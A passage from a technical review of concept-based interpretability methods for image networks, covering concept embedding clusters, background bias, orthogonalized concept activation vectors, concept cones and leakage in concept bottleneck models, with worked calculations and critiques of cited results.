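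They measure the overlap between concepts by purity, the share of vectors that belong to the most common concept in their cluster. On MS COCO, purity ranged from 0.22 in DETR's last encoder layer to 0.61 in SWIN's last layer, and on PASCAL VOC it reached 0.72. They don't give a chance level, which depends on how they drew the samples. People account for 500 of the 3,212 segmentations, so a single cluster containing everything would have a purity of 0.16. With 50 examples of each concept, sorting them at random into 17 clusters would give about 0.12. A purity of 0.22 is a little better than chance, particularly since the procedure uses the labels to decide which branches to split. A purity of 0.61 is far above chance but still leaves a lot of mixing.

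The results for nearest neighbours are similar. Mikriukov and colleagues ranked the vectors by distance from each query and scored the five closest, where 1 means all five show the same concept as the query. Average scores ranged from 0.28 in a middle layer of ViT to 0.73 in DETR's second encoder layer. They report that more than 20 per cent of immediate neighbours belong to another concept, compared with the more than 90 per cent expected if neighbours were random.

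For the concept "car", both detectors had separate clusters for near, middle-distance and distant cars, while the classifiers had only the first two. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that classifiers miss distant cars because their training pictures show objects close up and their deeper layers have low resolution. Pictures of people clustered by activity, such as tennis, skiing and surfing.

Clusters alone are weak evidence for sub-concepts, because hierarchical clustering divides even a single round cloud of points into branches, and here the analyst chose where to cut the tree. Two detectors with different architectures produced the same three groups, which is stronger evidence. But distance also changes the fitting problem, because a distant car covers few pixels and has to be separated from more of the scene.

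The outliers included a capybara with only its outline marked in the mask, a "person" picture that showed just a hand, and blurred pictures of cats. Finding such pictures is useful for cleaning a dataset. Mikriukov and colleagues assume that models are more likely to fail on them, but leave testing this to future work.

### Does one vector really do worse?

If single vectors miss important sub-concepts, vectors fitted to smaller groups should segment better. The table compares the two kinds of vectors by IoU (the ratio of shared area to total area), averaged over all MS COCO concepts, in the layers that Mikriukov and colleagues used to measure separation.

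| Network | Purity | LoCE, on its own image | Best-matching cluster average | Average of all LoCEs | Net2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| EfficientNet | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| DETR | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| ViT | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| SWIN | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.54 |

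Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that the cluster averages do about as well as Net2Vec or slightly better, and they attribute the drop from local to global vectors to a loss of information about sub-concepts. This is plausible for the two detectors, but the comparison favours the cluster averages because it uses the best-matching one, while Net2Vec has a single vector for everything. Even with this advantage, the cluster averages do clearly worse than Net2Vec in ViT and SWIN.

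In EfficientNet, ViT and SWIN, one Net2Vec vector segments a concept almost exactly as well as vectors fitted to each image and tested on that same image. So the concept's pixels don't need different vectors in different images, at least for segmentation. Yet in SWIN the average of all the LoCEs reaches only 0.20. The local vectors there seem to be scattered mainly because many different vectors can solve the problem for a single image. (Failed fits also lower the LoCE figures. In a test on 950 images, 10 per cent of the fits in this ViT layer failed completely.)

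A fairer test would be to train a new Net2Vec vector on each cluster and compare it with the vector for the whole concept on new images.

### Spread from the background

A simplified calculation shows how the background alone can create both sub-concepts and overlap. Suppose the vector for image $i$ is the difference between the concept's average activation $m$ and the background's:

$$v_i = m - b_i$$

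If the network represents every cow in exactly the same way, all the spread among the cow vectors comes from $b_i$. Cows on a meadow and cows on a beach then form two clusters, although the network has only one representation of a cow. Now let $m_{\text{cow}}$ and $m_{\text{horse}}$ have length 1 and a cosine of 0.5, and let the meadow and the beach have perpendicular directions of length 1. The distances are

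$$\lVert v_{\text{cow, meadow}} - v_{\text{horse, meadow}}\rVert = \lVert m_{\text{cow}} - m_{\text{horse}}\rVert = 1, \qquad \lVert v_{\text{cow, meadow}} - v_{\text{cow, beach}}\rVert = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41.$$

The cow on the meadow is closer to a horse on the same meadow than to another cow on a beach. Low purity could therefore come from shared scenery, even if the network never confuses cows with horses.

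Mikriukov and colleagues know that their vectors depend on context and regard this as an advantage for some purposes. A search with the vector of a cat next to a monitor returns other cats next to monitors or laptops, which is useful for image search. But this dependence on context also means that the skiing and surfing clusters may partly be clusters of snow and water.

In a follow-up, *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) measured this directly for more than 50 concepts and seven networks. They cut out objects and pasted them onto random scenes, patchworks of scenes or generated backgrounds. Changing the backgrounds in training produced clearly different vectors, and the local vectors changed most. Averaging the local vectors over a whole concept removed most of the difference. But if all the images in a cluster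 share a background, averaging over that cluster won't remove the background's effect.

Global vectors depend on the background too. With the Net2Vec vector for "boat", segmentation was 21 per cent better on open land than on random backgrounds and 38 per cent worse in front of machinery. Schwalbe and colleagues warn particularly about animals on roads, which matter for automated driving, but the losses they measured there were modest. For red foxes, segmentation was 0.9 per cent worse with Net2Vec and 2.4 per cent worse with averaged LoCEs. They also found that averaged LoCEs segmented slightly better than Net2Vec (0.48 against 0.45 in late layers). The earlier comparison found the reverse, so the ranking seems to depend on the training settings.

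Their design can also distinguish background bias in the network from bias in the example pictures. If a vector trained on random backgrounds still does badly on images with machinery in the background, the problem is probably in the network. Randomizing backgrounds would also help with sub-concepts. If near and distant cars still form separate clusters afterwards, the scenery is unlikely to be the reason.

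### Spread from the fitting

Mikriukov and colleagues also tested whether small disturbances to the images change the vectors. They added noise to 950 images, fitted new vectors with the same masks, and measured the correlation between the old and new vectors. With random noise at 10 per cent of the maximum brightness, most correlations were above 0.6, though the correlation in SWIN's last layer was only 0.47. When they turned 1 per cent of the pixels black or white, the correlations ranged from 0.82 in ViT's last layer to 0.40 in DETR's second encoder layer.

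The paper describes the vectors as consistently robust, which overstates their robustness in some of these layers. For centred vectors of equal length, a correlation of 0.40 means that the squared distance between the old and new vectors is 60 per cent of that between two uncorrelated ones. The paper uses DETR's second encoder layer to illustrate the confusion between cars, buses and trucks. Stronger noise may change what the network detects, so the fitting may not cause all of this instability.

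The noise tests don't check whether noise moves a vector less than swapping one car for another does, which is what matters for sub-concepts. They also don't show how wide a range of vectors would fit the same mask. Schwalbe and colleagues note that a vector typically has up to 500 weights, while one image may provide as few as 256 positions in the activation map. With more weights than positions, a flat boundary can usually fit any mask at that resolution. An analyst could check for this by fitting vectors to arbitrary patches of the same size and testing whether they cluster as neatly as the car vectors do.

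### Is "truck" a concept?

The concepts "car", "bus" and "truck" had low separation in all six networks. In DETR's second encoder layer, the index was 0.14 for cars and 0.11 for both buses and trucks, compared with 0.73 for zebras. Mikriukov and colleagues examined the mixed clusters and found two causes. Annotators had sometimes given the same part of a picture two labels, such as "car" and "truck", so nearly identical masks produced nearly identical vectors. The "truck" label is also broad, and in MS COCO it includes vans, pickups and semi-trailers. The clusters for cars and buses were more distinct from each other, but trucks appeared in both.

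Both causes can produce overlap without a fault in the network. Double labels are an error in the data. A van looks more like a minibus than a semi-trailer, so a network that places it near the buses may be representing its shape correctly. The four classifiers were trained on ImageNet, which has separate classes for pickups, moving vans and trailer trucks but none for trucks in general, so their training didn't require them to group trucks together. The overlap in these networks mainly shows that "truck" is a human category that doesn't follow visual similarity.

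The detectors differ because their training data did include "truck" as a label. If they still mix trucks with cars in the final output, the overlap is a problem whatever its cause. Mikriukov and colleagues say this confusion might lead to detection errors, but they don't compare the overlapping vectors with the models' actual mistakes. They propose splitting "truck" into vans, pickups and semi-trailers. If that removed the overlap, the cause would be the original category.

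### Gaussian models of concept scores

A distribution can also describe how strongly concepts appear in each class. Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues (2023), in *CLIP-QDA*, use CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. For each picture they compute a list $z$ of scores for concepts such as "pointy-eared", and they assume that within class $c$ these scores follow one Gaussian:

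$$p(z \mid c) = \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c), \qquad p(c \mid z) = \frac{p_c\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_c, \Sigma_c)}{\sum_{c'} p_{c'}\, \mathcal{N}(z;\, \mu_{c'}, \Sigma_{c'})}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of pictures in class $c$. Over pictures of cats and cars, the scores for "pointy-eared" have two peaks, one for each class. The model explicitly allows these distributions to overlap. It can also explain a prediction by calculating, for each concept, the smallest change in the score that would change the predicted class, measured in standard deviations. An explanation might be that a picture would no longer be classified as a cat if its "pointy-eared" score fell by two standard deviations.

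The assumption fails when a concept is ambiguous within a class. For aeroplanes, the scores for "multi-doored" don't follow a bell curve, which Kazmierczak and colleagues attribute to the mix of planes with no door, one door or several. This is the sub-concept problem again, because a single Gaussian has only one peak. The fit also got worse as they increased the number of concepts from 10 to 20.

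| Dataset | Number of concepts | Accuracy, CLIP-QDA | Accuracy, linear classifier on the same scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonuMAI (monuments) | 20 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| MIT scenes | 25 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| PASCAL-Part | 80 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| ImageNet | 5,000 | 0.60 | 0.81 |

Kazmierczak and colleagues suggest that the failure of the Gaussian assumption explains the decline, and it probably contributes. But with 5,000 concepts, each covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$ has about 12.5 million separate values to estimate, and ImageNet has only about 1,300 training images per class. Estimates from so few images would be poor even if the scores were Gaussian.

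Some recent work still models each class with a single Gaussian. *Dynamic Distribution-Aware Uncertainty Tracking in Vision-Language Representation Learning* (2026) does this for CLIP's image vectors, citing studies that found it a good approximation.

Other methods use a distribution to represent uncertainty about a concept in a particular picture. In the stochastic bottleneck models described in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025), the network predicts a mean and a variance for each concept instead of a single score. A high variance is meant to indicate uncertainty about whether, say, the wing is striped. But *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one such model often gave low uncertainty for visibly unclear concepts, based on a small set of example pictures.

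*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) instead compares a picture's concept scores with a learned prototype for the class, and interprets the difference for each concept as uncertainty. This mistakes variation within a class for uncertainty. If most aeroplanes in the training data have several doors, an ordinary plane with one door will count as uncertain, even if the door is clearly visible.

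The closest recent relative of the distribution approach comes from language models. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, fitted mixtures of up to 32,000 Gaussians to the activations of two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each Gaussian has its own centre $\mu_k$ and ten directions, the columns of $W_k$, along which activations vary locally:

$$h = \mu_k + W_k z + \varepsilon$$

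The fit uses no concept labels or masks. Because it describes the activations themselves, it avoids the ambiguity of vectors that separate an object from its background. Broad concepts such as emotions covered several neighbouring Gaussians. Moving an activation towards a Gaussian's centre steered the models' text, so at least some of these regions affect what the models write. In most settings, this worked better than steering with single directions from sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as combinations of a fixed set of directions.

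How finely a concept divides still depends on the analyst's settings and on the model. As the number of Gaussians increased, most of the Gaussians in Gemma became narrow, often covering a single word in different contexts. In Llama, most still covered broad themes even when there were 32,000 of them.

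## Can entangled directions be separated after training?

An analyst can make overlapping CAVs perpendicular without retraining the network. Erogullari and colleagues do this by fitting the vectors of all concepts together, with a penalty for every pair that isn't at right angles. They start from Pattern-CAVs, which for yes-or-no concepts point along the difference of means. For concept $i$ out of $n$, they define orthogonality as

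$$O_i = 1 - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i} |\cos(v_i, v_j)|.$$

It is 1 when $v_i$ is perpendicular to all the other vectors and 0 when they all lie on the same line. The two CAVs from the earlier worked example, with a cosine of 0.88, would each score 0.12. The new loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha\, \lVert CC^\top - I\rVert_F^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAV}}$ is the original pattern objective, $C$ has one CAV per row and $I$ is the identity matrix. If the rows have length 1, $CC^\top$ is the table of cosines, and the penalty adds up the squares of all the off-diagonal ones. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two goals. At zero the CAVs stay as they were, while a very large $\alpha$ gives perpendicular vectors that may no longer point towards their concepts.

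An analyst who cares about particular pairs, such as beard and necktie, can multiply their entries in $CC^\top - I$ by a factor $\beta$. The entries are squared after this scaling, so $\beta = 100$ makes a pair count 10,000 times as much as the others.

### What happened to the vectors

Erogullari and colleagues tested this on the 40 attributes of CelebA and on FunnyBirds, a dataset of computer-generated birds. They generated the birds so that 70 per cent of those with a given beak had one tail, with the rest split equally between the other two. For each dataset they trained two image classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet18, and fitted CAVs in the last convolutional layer.

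After 300 rounds of fine-tuning, the CAVs were perpendicular or very nearly so in every experiment. To check that they still pointed towards their concepts, the researchers used the AUROC, the chance that a random picture with the concept has a higher value along the vector than a random picture without it. In most experiments, the AUROC rose at first, then fell and settled slightly below its starting value. It increased most for "pale skin", decreased most for "young" and barely changed for "black hair". Of the 21 values of $\alpha$ tested, from $10^{-10}$ to $10^{10}$, those between $10^{-4}$ and 1 gave both high orthogonality and a high AUROC, while larger values made the AUROC drop sharply.

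High orthogonality is easy to reach because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. In 512 dimensions, 40 random vectors would have an average orthogonality of about 0.96. The AUROC is therefore the more important result, but it can't show that a vector is correct either. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.6 and a noise variance of 1, the entangled vector $u_1 + 0.6\,u_2$ has an AUROC of 0.93 and the true direction $u_1$ only 0.92, because the second concept helps to predict the first. Successful separation should therefore lower the AUROC slightly, but a slightly wrong vector could cause the same drop.

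### Adding a necktie and removing a timestamp

Steering is a more direct test because it shows what else changes with the target concept. Erogullari and colleagues used a diffusion autoencoder, an image generator that encodes a portrait as a vector and decodes the vector back into an image. Moving the vector along the ordinary "necktie" CAV added a necktie, but also a moustache and eyeglasses. Moving it along the orthogonalised CAV added the necktie with much less effect on the rest of the face. They showed this in example portraits and did not count how often it happened across many.

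They tested removal more systematically by planting a shortcut. They put a timestamp on 40 per cent of the pictures of blond people and on 0.5 per cent of the others. They also added a white box to half of the pictures with a timestamp and to 10 per cent of those without. They then trained a VGG16 to recognize blond hair. As intended, the classifier came to rely on the timestamp, and it did poorly when every test picture had one.

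To suppress the shortcut, they subtracted the activations along the timestamp CAV while the network was running. With the ordinary CAV, accuracy improved only slightly on pictures with timestamps and fell significantly on clean ones. With the orthogonalised CAV, fitted with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 100$, the classifier did well on both. The ordinary CAV probably did worse because timestamps were 80 times as common on blond people, so it also pointed towards blond hair, and subtracting it removed part of what the classifier needed. Heatmaps were consistent with this explanation, since more of the orthogonalised CAV's relevance fell on the timestamp itself and less on things like the box.

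### When does orthogonalization find the right direction?

In the earlier worked example, the network stored two concepts in perpendicular directions $u_1$ and $u_2$, but a correlation of 0.6 in the probe dataset gave CAVs along

$$v_1 = u_1 + 0.6\,u_2, \qquad v_2 = 0.6\,u_1 + u_2.$$

The two vectors are 28 degrees apart, and each is 31 degrees from its stored direction. Symmetric orthogonalization turns them away from each other by equal amounts until they form a right angle. Here each vector turns 31 degrees, which recovers $u_1$ and $u_2$ exactly.

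This isn't a coincidence of the numbers. Let the labels $t_i$ be +1 or −1, let the activations be $h = \sum_j t_j u_j$ plus noise that is unrelated to the labels, and let $K$ be the covariance matrix of the labels. Among all sets of perpendicular vectors $w_i$ of length 1, the pattern objective is lowest for the set that maximizes

$$\sum_i w_i\cdot \text{cov}(h, t_i) = \sum_{i,j} K_{ij}\; w_i\cdot u_j.$$

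If no label is a linear function of the others, the unique maximum is $w_i = u_i$. The method can then recover any number of concepts, however correlated their labels are, as long as the network stores the concepts at right angles and with equal strength.

Now suppose the network stores the concepts 60 degrees apart. Symmetric orthogonalization still gives vectors 90 degrees apart, so each ends up 15 degrees from its stored direction, on the side away from the other concept. The table also shows the side effect of a step along the first CAV, measured as the change in the second concept per unit change in the first.

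| Stored angle | Correlation in probe dataset | Error before | Error after | Side effect before | Side effect after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.6 | 31° | 0° | 0.6 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.6 | 22° | 15° | 0.6 | −0.27 |
| 60° | 0 | 0° | 15° | 0 | −0.27 |

In the middle row, orthogonalization overcorrects but still improves the vector. In the last row, it introduces errors into CAVs that were already correct.

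When the labels of both concepts are available for the same pictures, there is a way to remove the effect of the correlation without assuming an angle. Whatever the stored directions $s_1$ and $s_2$ are, the CAVs in this example are $v_1 = s_1 + 0.6\,s_2$ and $v_2 = 0.6\,s_1 + s_2$, so

$$v_1 - 0.6\,v_2 = (1 - 0.36)\,s_1 = 0.64\,s_1.$$

A regression of the activations on both labels together would give the same result. It relies on the concepts' effects being additive, and it becomes unstable as the correlation approaches 1, but the 0.6 comes from the labels, not a guess about the network. CelebA has all the labels needed. Rane and colleagues make a related criticism of probes and CAVs in general, arguing that a method that analyses one concept at a time can't separate its contribution from those of correlated concepts.

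Neither approach helps with unlabelled concepts. Suppose the CAVs for "beard" and "necktie" both include a component of a third, unlabelled concept, as in $u_1 + 0.6\,u_3$ and $u_2 + 0.6\,u_3$. Orthogonalization makes them perpendicular to each other, but each one's cosine with $u_3$ falls only from 0.51 to 0.46. CelebA labels "male", but not jackets or collars, so a "necktie" vector could be perpendicular to the vectors for all 39 other attributes and still add a collar.

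### Are concepts stored at right angles?

The best argument that entangled directions should be separable comes from networks that recognize familiar concepts in new combinations. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) consider linear classifiers trained on only some of the possible combinations, such as red squares and blue circles. They prove that for these classifiers to work on all combinations, and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted subset they were trained on, the network must represent each picture as a sum of one part per concept. The change from red to blue must also be perpendicular to the change from square to circle. The proof covers concepts with two values and a standard form of training.

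They then measured these angles in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three families of pretrained image encoders. The average cosine between changes in different concepts was about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder. A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to 84 degrees, so making two such vectors orthogonal would mean rotating each by only about 3 degrees. Orthogonality therefore seems a good approximation for colours, shapes and positions.

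Perpendicular vectors are a much worse target for many of the attributes in CelebA. The theory of Uselis and colleagues places no constraint on the directions for values of the same concept, such as red and blue, and CelebA has separate labels for black, blond, brown and grey hair, which are values of one concept. It also has labels for both "goatee" and "no beard". Adding a goatee should reduce "no beard", so a method that makes these two vectors perpendicular removes an overlap that comes from what the labels mean. In FunnyBirds, each bird has one of four beaks, so each beak label follows from the other three, and the four differences of means span only three dimensions. Four perpendicular vectors need a fourth dimension, which the differences between beaks don't determine.

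A network can keep two concepts separate without storing them in perpendicular directions. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, distinguish the vector $a_i$ that stores a feature from the vector $b_i$ that reads it, much like the patterns and filters described earlier. A perfect reading requires that $b_i\cdot a_i = 1$ and that $b_i$ be perpendicular to every other $a_j$. The stored vectors can be at any angle to each other, provided they are linearly independent. For example, $a_1 = (1, 0)$ and $a_2 = (0.5, 0.87)$ are 60 degrees apart. The readers $b_1 = (1, -0.58)$ and $b_2 = (0, 1.15)$, which are 120 degrees apart, separate them completely. Garg and colleagues prove that such arrangements are possible even when a layer stores far more features than it has neurons.

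This suggests a different penalty. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) fits a detector and a signal vector for each concept, and penalizes overlap between one concept's detector and another's signal vector rather than between the two signal vectors. This overlap is more relevant to steering because, when it is zero, a step along signal vector $a_1$ doesn't change the output of detector $b_2$.

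Angles also depend on the scale of the neurons, which can change without affecting the outputs. Doubling the first neuron's activations turns the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are 53 degrees apart. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the training objective of a language model doesn't fix the ordinary inner product either, yet reports that unrelated concepts tend to be almost perpendicular. But *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that such claims became less convincing after researchers observed that even random concepts can be almost perpendicular in high dimensions.

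Orthogonality is different from statistical independence, although Erogullari and colleagues write that cosines near 0 "suggest orthogonality and independence". In the example with perpendicular $u_1$ and $u_2$, the values along the two directions have a correlation of 0.6 because the concepts have that correlation in the pictures. Correct vectors should preserve it. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves that, in general, whether two vectors are perpendicular does not determine whether the values along them are independent. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) proposes defining concepts by their orthogonal effects on the data while allowing them to be statistically dependent. That definition concerns how concepts change an image, not the angles in a classifier's hidden layer.

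### Subspaces that matter for the prediction

Some methods give each concept several dimensions instead of one. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, divide a layer into perpendicular subspaces without using concept labels. They choose the subspaces by relevance, meaning how much each contributes to the output. If the columns of $U_k$ span subspace $k$, its relevance for one picture is

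$$R_k = (U_k^\top a)\cdot(U_k^\top c),$$

where $a$ is the activation vector and $c$ describes how the output responds to the activations. In the simplest version $c$ is the gradient. For a subspace with a single direction $v$, the relevance is then $(v\cdot a)(v\cdot c)$, the amount of the concept in the picture times the sensitivity that TCAV uses.

Their main method looks for subspaces that each have high relevance for some pictures, while keeping the total relevance balanced between them. For the class "basketball", four subspaces picked out the court, the outfits, the faces and the ball. The subspaces are at right angles partly to guarantee that their relevance adds up to the total. This works even if the network doesn't store these concepts at right angles.

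To test their subspaces, Chormai and colleagues removed the image patches most relevant to each subspace and measured how quickly the output fell, with lower scores being better. For one VGG16, the undivided explanation scored 5.97, four random subspaces 4.07, subspaces built from NetDissect's labelled filters 3.36, and their own subspaces 2.81. Much of the improvement therefore comes from simply dividing the layer into subspaces, even random ones.

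Chormai and colleagues also used the method on a known shortcut. The same VGG16 relies on watermarks of Chinese characters to recognize cartons, and one of its four subspaces for that class distinguished pictures with and without the watermark, with an AUROC of 0.909. Adding watermarks to a quarter of the pictures of other classes lowered accuracy from about 82 to 76 per cent. Subtracting the subspace's relevance from the output recovered 3.6 percentage points, compared with 4.8 for retraining the last layer, which required pictures with artificial watermarks. The subspace also contained contributions other than the watermark's, so they subtracted only relevance above its average for the class.

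### Concept cones

Li, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Latent Embeddings with Sparse Linear Concept Cones (SLiCC)*, drop the right angles between concepts. They represent a picture's activation vector as a sum of one component per concept, and each component as a combination of several learned vectors, called atoms:

$$h \approx \sum_j B_j\,\alpha_j, \qquad \alpha_j \geq 0, \qquad \alpha_j = 0 \text{ if the picture lacks concept } j.$$

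The columns of $B_j$ are the atoms of concept $j$, usually 5 to 20 of them. Because the coefficients can't be negative, the possible components form a cone. An "animal" cone can have dogs near one edge and horses near another, so it can preserve sub-concepts that a single CAV would average away. Because all concepts are fitted together, "animal" doesn't have to account for grass if "grass" has its own label. The method assumes that components add together and that the labels cover what is in the picture. Any unlabelled content must go into a labelled cone or remain unexplained.

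Li and colleagues tested the cones by image search. Given a picture of a dog and a bicycle, the task is to find other pictures of dogs using only the "animal" component. The training labels included "animal" but not "dog". The table gives the average precision of the first 20 results for one CLIP encoder.

| What the search uses | MS COCO photographs | Collages of CIFAR-100 pictures |
|---|---|---|
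| The whole activation vector | 0.694 | 0.450 |
| Component fitted with the target concept's cone alone | 0.785 | 0.658 |
| Component fitted together with the picture's other concepts | 0.739 | 0.721 |

The jointly fitted component is more thoroughly separated, but it did worse on photographs. Li and colleagues explain that information shared between concepts can help to find similar pictures. The results on collages support this explanation. Each collage combines two or three unrelated pictures at random, so the surroundings carry no information about the target, and the jointly fitted component did better on them. All four encoders showed the same contrast. The constraint on the coefficients also mattered. In a neural-network version of the method, allowing negative coefficients lowered the result for photographs from 0.810 to 0.664, which is worse than searching with the whole vector.

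Pairs of atoms from different concepts had an average cosine of 0.000, with a standard deviation of 0.134. Random directions would have the same average but less than a third of the standard deviation, so many of these pairs overlap far more than chance would produce. A method that forces right angles would have hidden this overlap.

### A cleaner intervention or a truer description?

The experiments with separated vectors mostly support their use for interventions. A "necktie" vector that adds fewer moustaches is better for editing portraits, whatever directions the network stores, and the analyst can check this by looking at the portraits. The same goes for the timestamp, where accuracy on both sets of test pictures measures success directly. In the search for dogs in photographs, however, complete separation was undesirable.

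The fitting imposed the right angle, so a claim about how the network represents neckties needs other evidence. For the planted timestamp, an analyst could use paired images, as Pahde and colleagues did, to check the CAV before and after orthogonalization. For neckties, the image generator could supply approximate pairs, but it might add its own entanglement.

The difference matters most for TCAV, because its score depends only on signs. Suppose the two concepts stored 60 degrees apart have a correlation of 0.6 in the probe dataset, and a class's output rises with the second concept and doesn't depend on the first. The first concept's ordinary CAV has a side effect of +0.6 on the second, so its TCAV score is 1. Orthogonalization changes the side effect to −0.27, which is less than half as large and would make steering cleaner. But the score is now 0, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that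 the first concept lowers the class's output.

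## When can the right concepts be recovered at all?

An analyst who has concept labels before training doesn't need to search a finished network for the concepts. The analyst can instead use the labels to train the two parts of a concept bottleneck model, a concept predictor $g$ with one output per concept and a head $l$:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = l(\hat c)$$

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the head learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the outputs of a finished concept predictor. Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimize

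$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\hat y, y) + \lambda \sum_j \mathcal{L}_j(\hat c_j, c_j),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the concept errors count.

They tested this on 36,369 knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and on the CUB bird photographs. The joint model graded arthritis slightly more accurately than an ordinary network, but it misclassified 19.9 per cent of the birds, compared with the ordinary network's 17.5 per cent. Its average error on the bird attributes was about 3 per cent, against 9 per cent for linear probes on the ordinary network. The model's main attraction is that people can correct its concept predictions. A radiologist who sees that a predicted bone spur is really an artefact can change that number, and the head recomputes the grade.

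Concept whitening also uses labels during training, but it doesn't require the network to compute its output from the concepts alone. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) replaces a normalization step in the network with two operations. The first subtracts the mean activation $\mu$ and multiplies by a matrix $W$ with $W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. Every axis then has variance 1, and no two axes are correlated. The second rotates the axes so that axis $j$ has the highest possible average value for examples of concept $j$.

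Uncorrelated axes are an odd target for correlated concepts. Take the earlier worked example without noise, where the network stores two concepts at right angles and their labels have a correlation of 0.6. Whitening followed by the best rotation gives the first axis the value

$$z_1 = 1.19\,c_1 - 0.40\,c_2.$$

The value on the first concept's axis is 0.79 when both concepts are present and 1.58 when only the first is, so that axis also depends on the second concept. Further training can't fix this. If each axis depended only on its own concept, the axes would be correlated, which whitening rules out.

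### Right answers from the wrong pixels

High concept accuracy is good evidence that a model has learned the right concepts only if the test pictures could expose wrong ones. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a model can learn spurious correlations and still score well on a skewed test set. Their bird labels make this easy because, to remove noise, they took a majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them. A model can then get the tail colour right by recognizing the species from the head, even when a branch hides the tail.

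Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, tested for this directly. They define a concept's local region $L_j(x)$ as a smallest set of pixels that suffices to determine it. Two of their three metrics look for the largest change in the predicted concept:

$$\text{leakage}_j = \max_{x' = x \text{ on } L_j(x)} |g_j(x') - g_j(x)|, \qquad \text{intervention}_j = \max_{x' \text{ in dataset},\; c'_j = c_j} |g_j(x') - g_j(x)|$$

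For locality leakage, an algorithm may change any pixels outside the concept's region. For locality intervention, it may only swap in another picture from the dataset that has the same label for the concept. The third metric, locality masking, compares the effect of blacking out the concept's region with that of blacking out the regions of unrelated concepts.

The first experiments used simple pictures of one to eight objects, each a triangle or a square, with shapes that were independent of each other. All the models reached perfect accuracy, but their leakage was at least 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and above 0.9 for networks with seven layers.

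This is a severe test, because the altered pictures don't have to resemble images the network would receive in use. However, a version that penalized large alterations still found high leakage. A seven-layer network did much better under masking. Blacking out the relevant object changed its prediction by 0.50 on average, compared with only 0.05 for an irrelevant object. The network relied mostly on the right object, although an adversary could override that reliance.

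The results on photographs are more worrying because they involve no adversary. In the bird photographs, masking the relevant part changed predictions by 0.113, and masking an irrelevant part changed them by 0.107. For everyday scenes from MS COCO, the figures were 0.144 and 0.095. In one example, blacking out a bird's tail did not change the predicted tail colour.

Training on more varied combinations of concepts reduced the intervention metric. With half of the available combinations, it fell to 0.06 for pictures of eight objects and to 0.14 for both kinds of photographs. However, a perfectly accurate predictor would score 0 on this metric whichever pixels it used, so the reduction shows that the models generalized better to new combinations but does not establish that they used the right pixels.

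Shallower convolutional networks had less leakage, even with the same number of parameters. Early stopping, weight decay and adversarial training didn't reduce leakage much without also lowering accuracy. Raman and colleagues also recommend newer bottleneck models that represent each concept by a vector or a probability distribution. On the synthetic pictures, these models lowered leakage from 1.00 to 0.72 and 0.64. But the effect of masking an irrelevant object rose from 0.05 to 0.36 and 0.33, so on that measure they were much worse than the ordinary model.

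A theorem in the same paper explains why correlated concepts invite this behaviour. Suppose a model already predicts some concepts perfectly. Call a value of one of them a cue if it determines another concept's value with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and suppose each cue occurs with probability at least $\beta$. With $s$ cues, there is a predictor that uses only the other concepts and has an error of at most

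$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

With ten cues, $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the bound is $0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08$. The second term is the chance that no cue is present, and it is valid only if the cues are roughly independent. If all ten were copies of one another, that chance could be 0.7. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find such a predictor, but the masked tails suggest that it sometimes does.

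### Values that carry too much

A predicted concept value can be accurate and still contain information about other concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, call a representation pure if it predicts other concepts no better than the true label would. To measure this, they train a small neural network to predict concept $j$ from the representation of concept $i$, and record its AUROC as $\pi_{ij}$. The oracle impurity score for $k$ concepts compares this table with the one obtained from the true labels:

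$$\text{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\lVert \pi(\hat c, c) - \pi(c, c)\rVert_F$$

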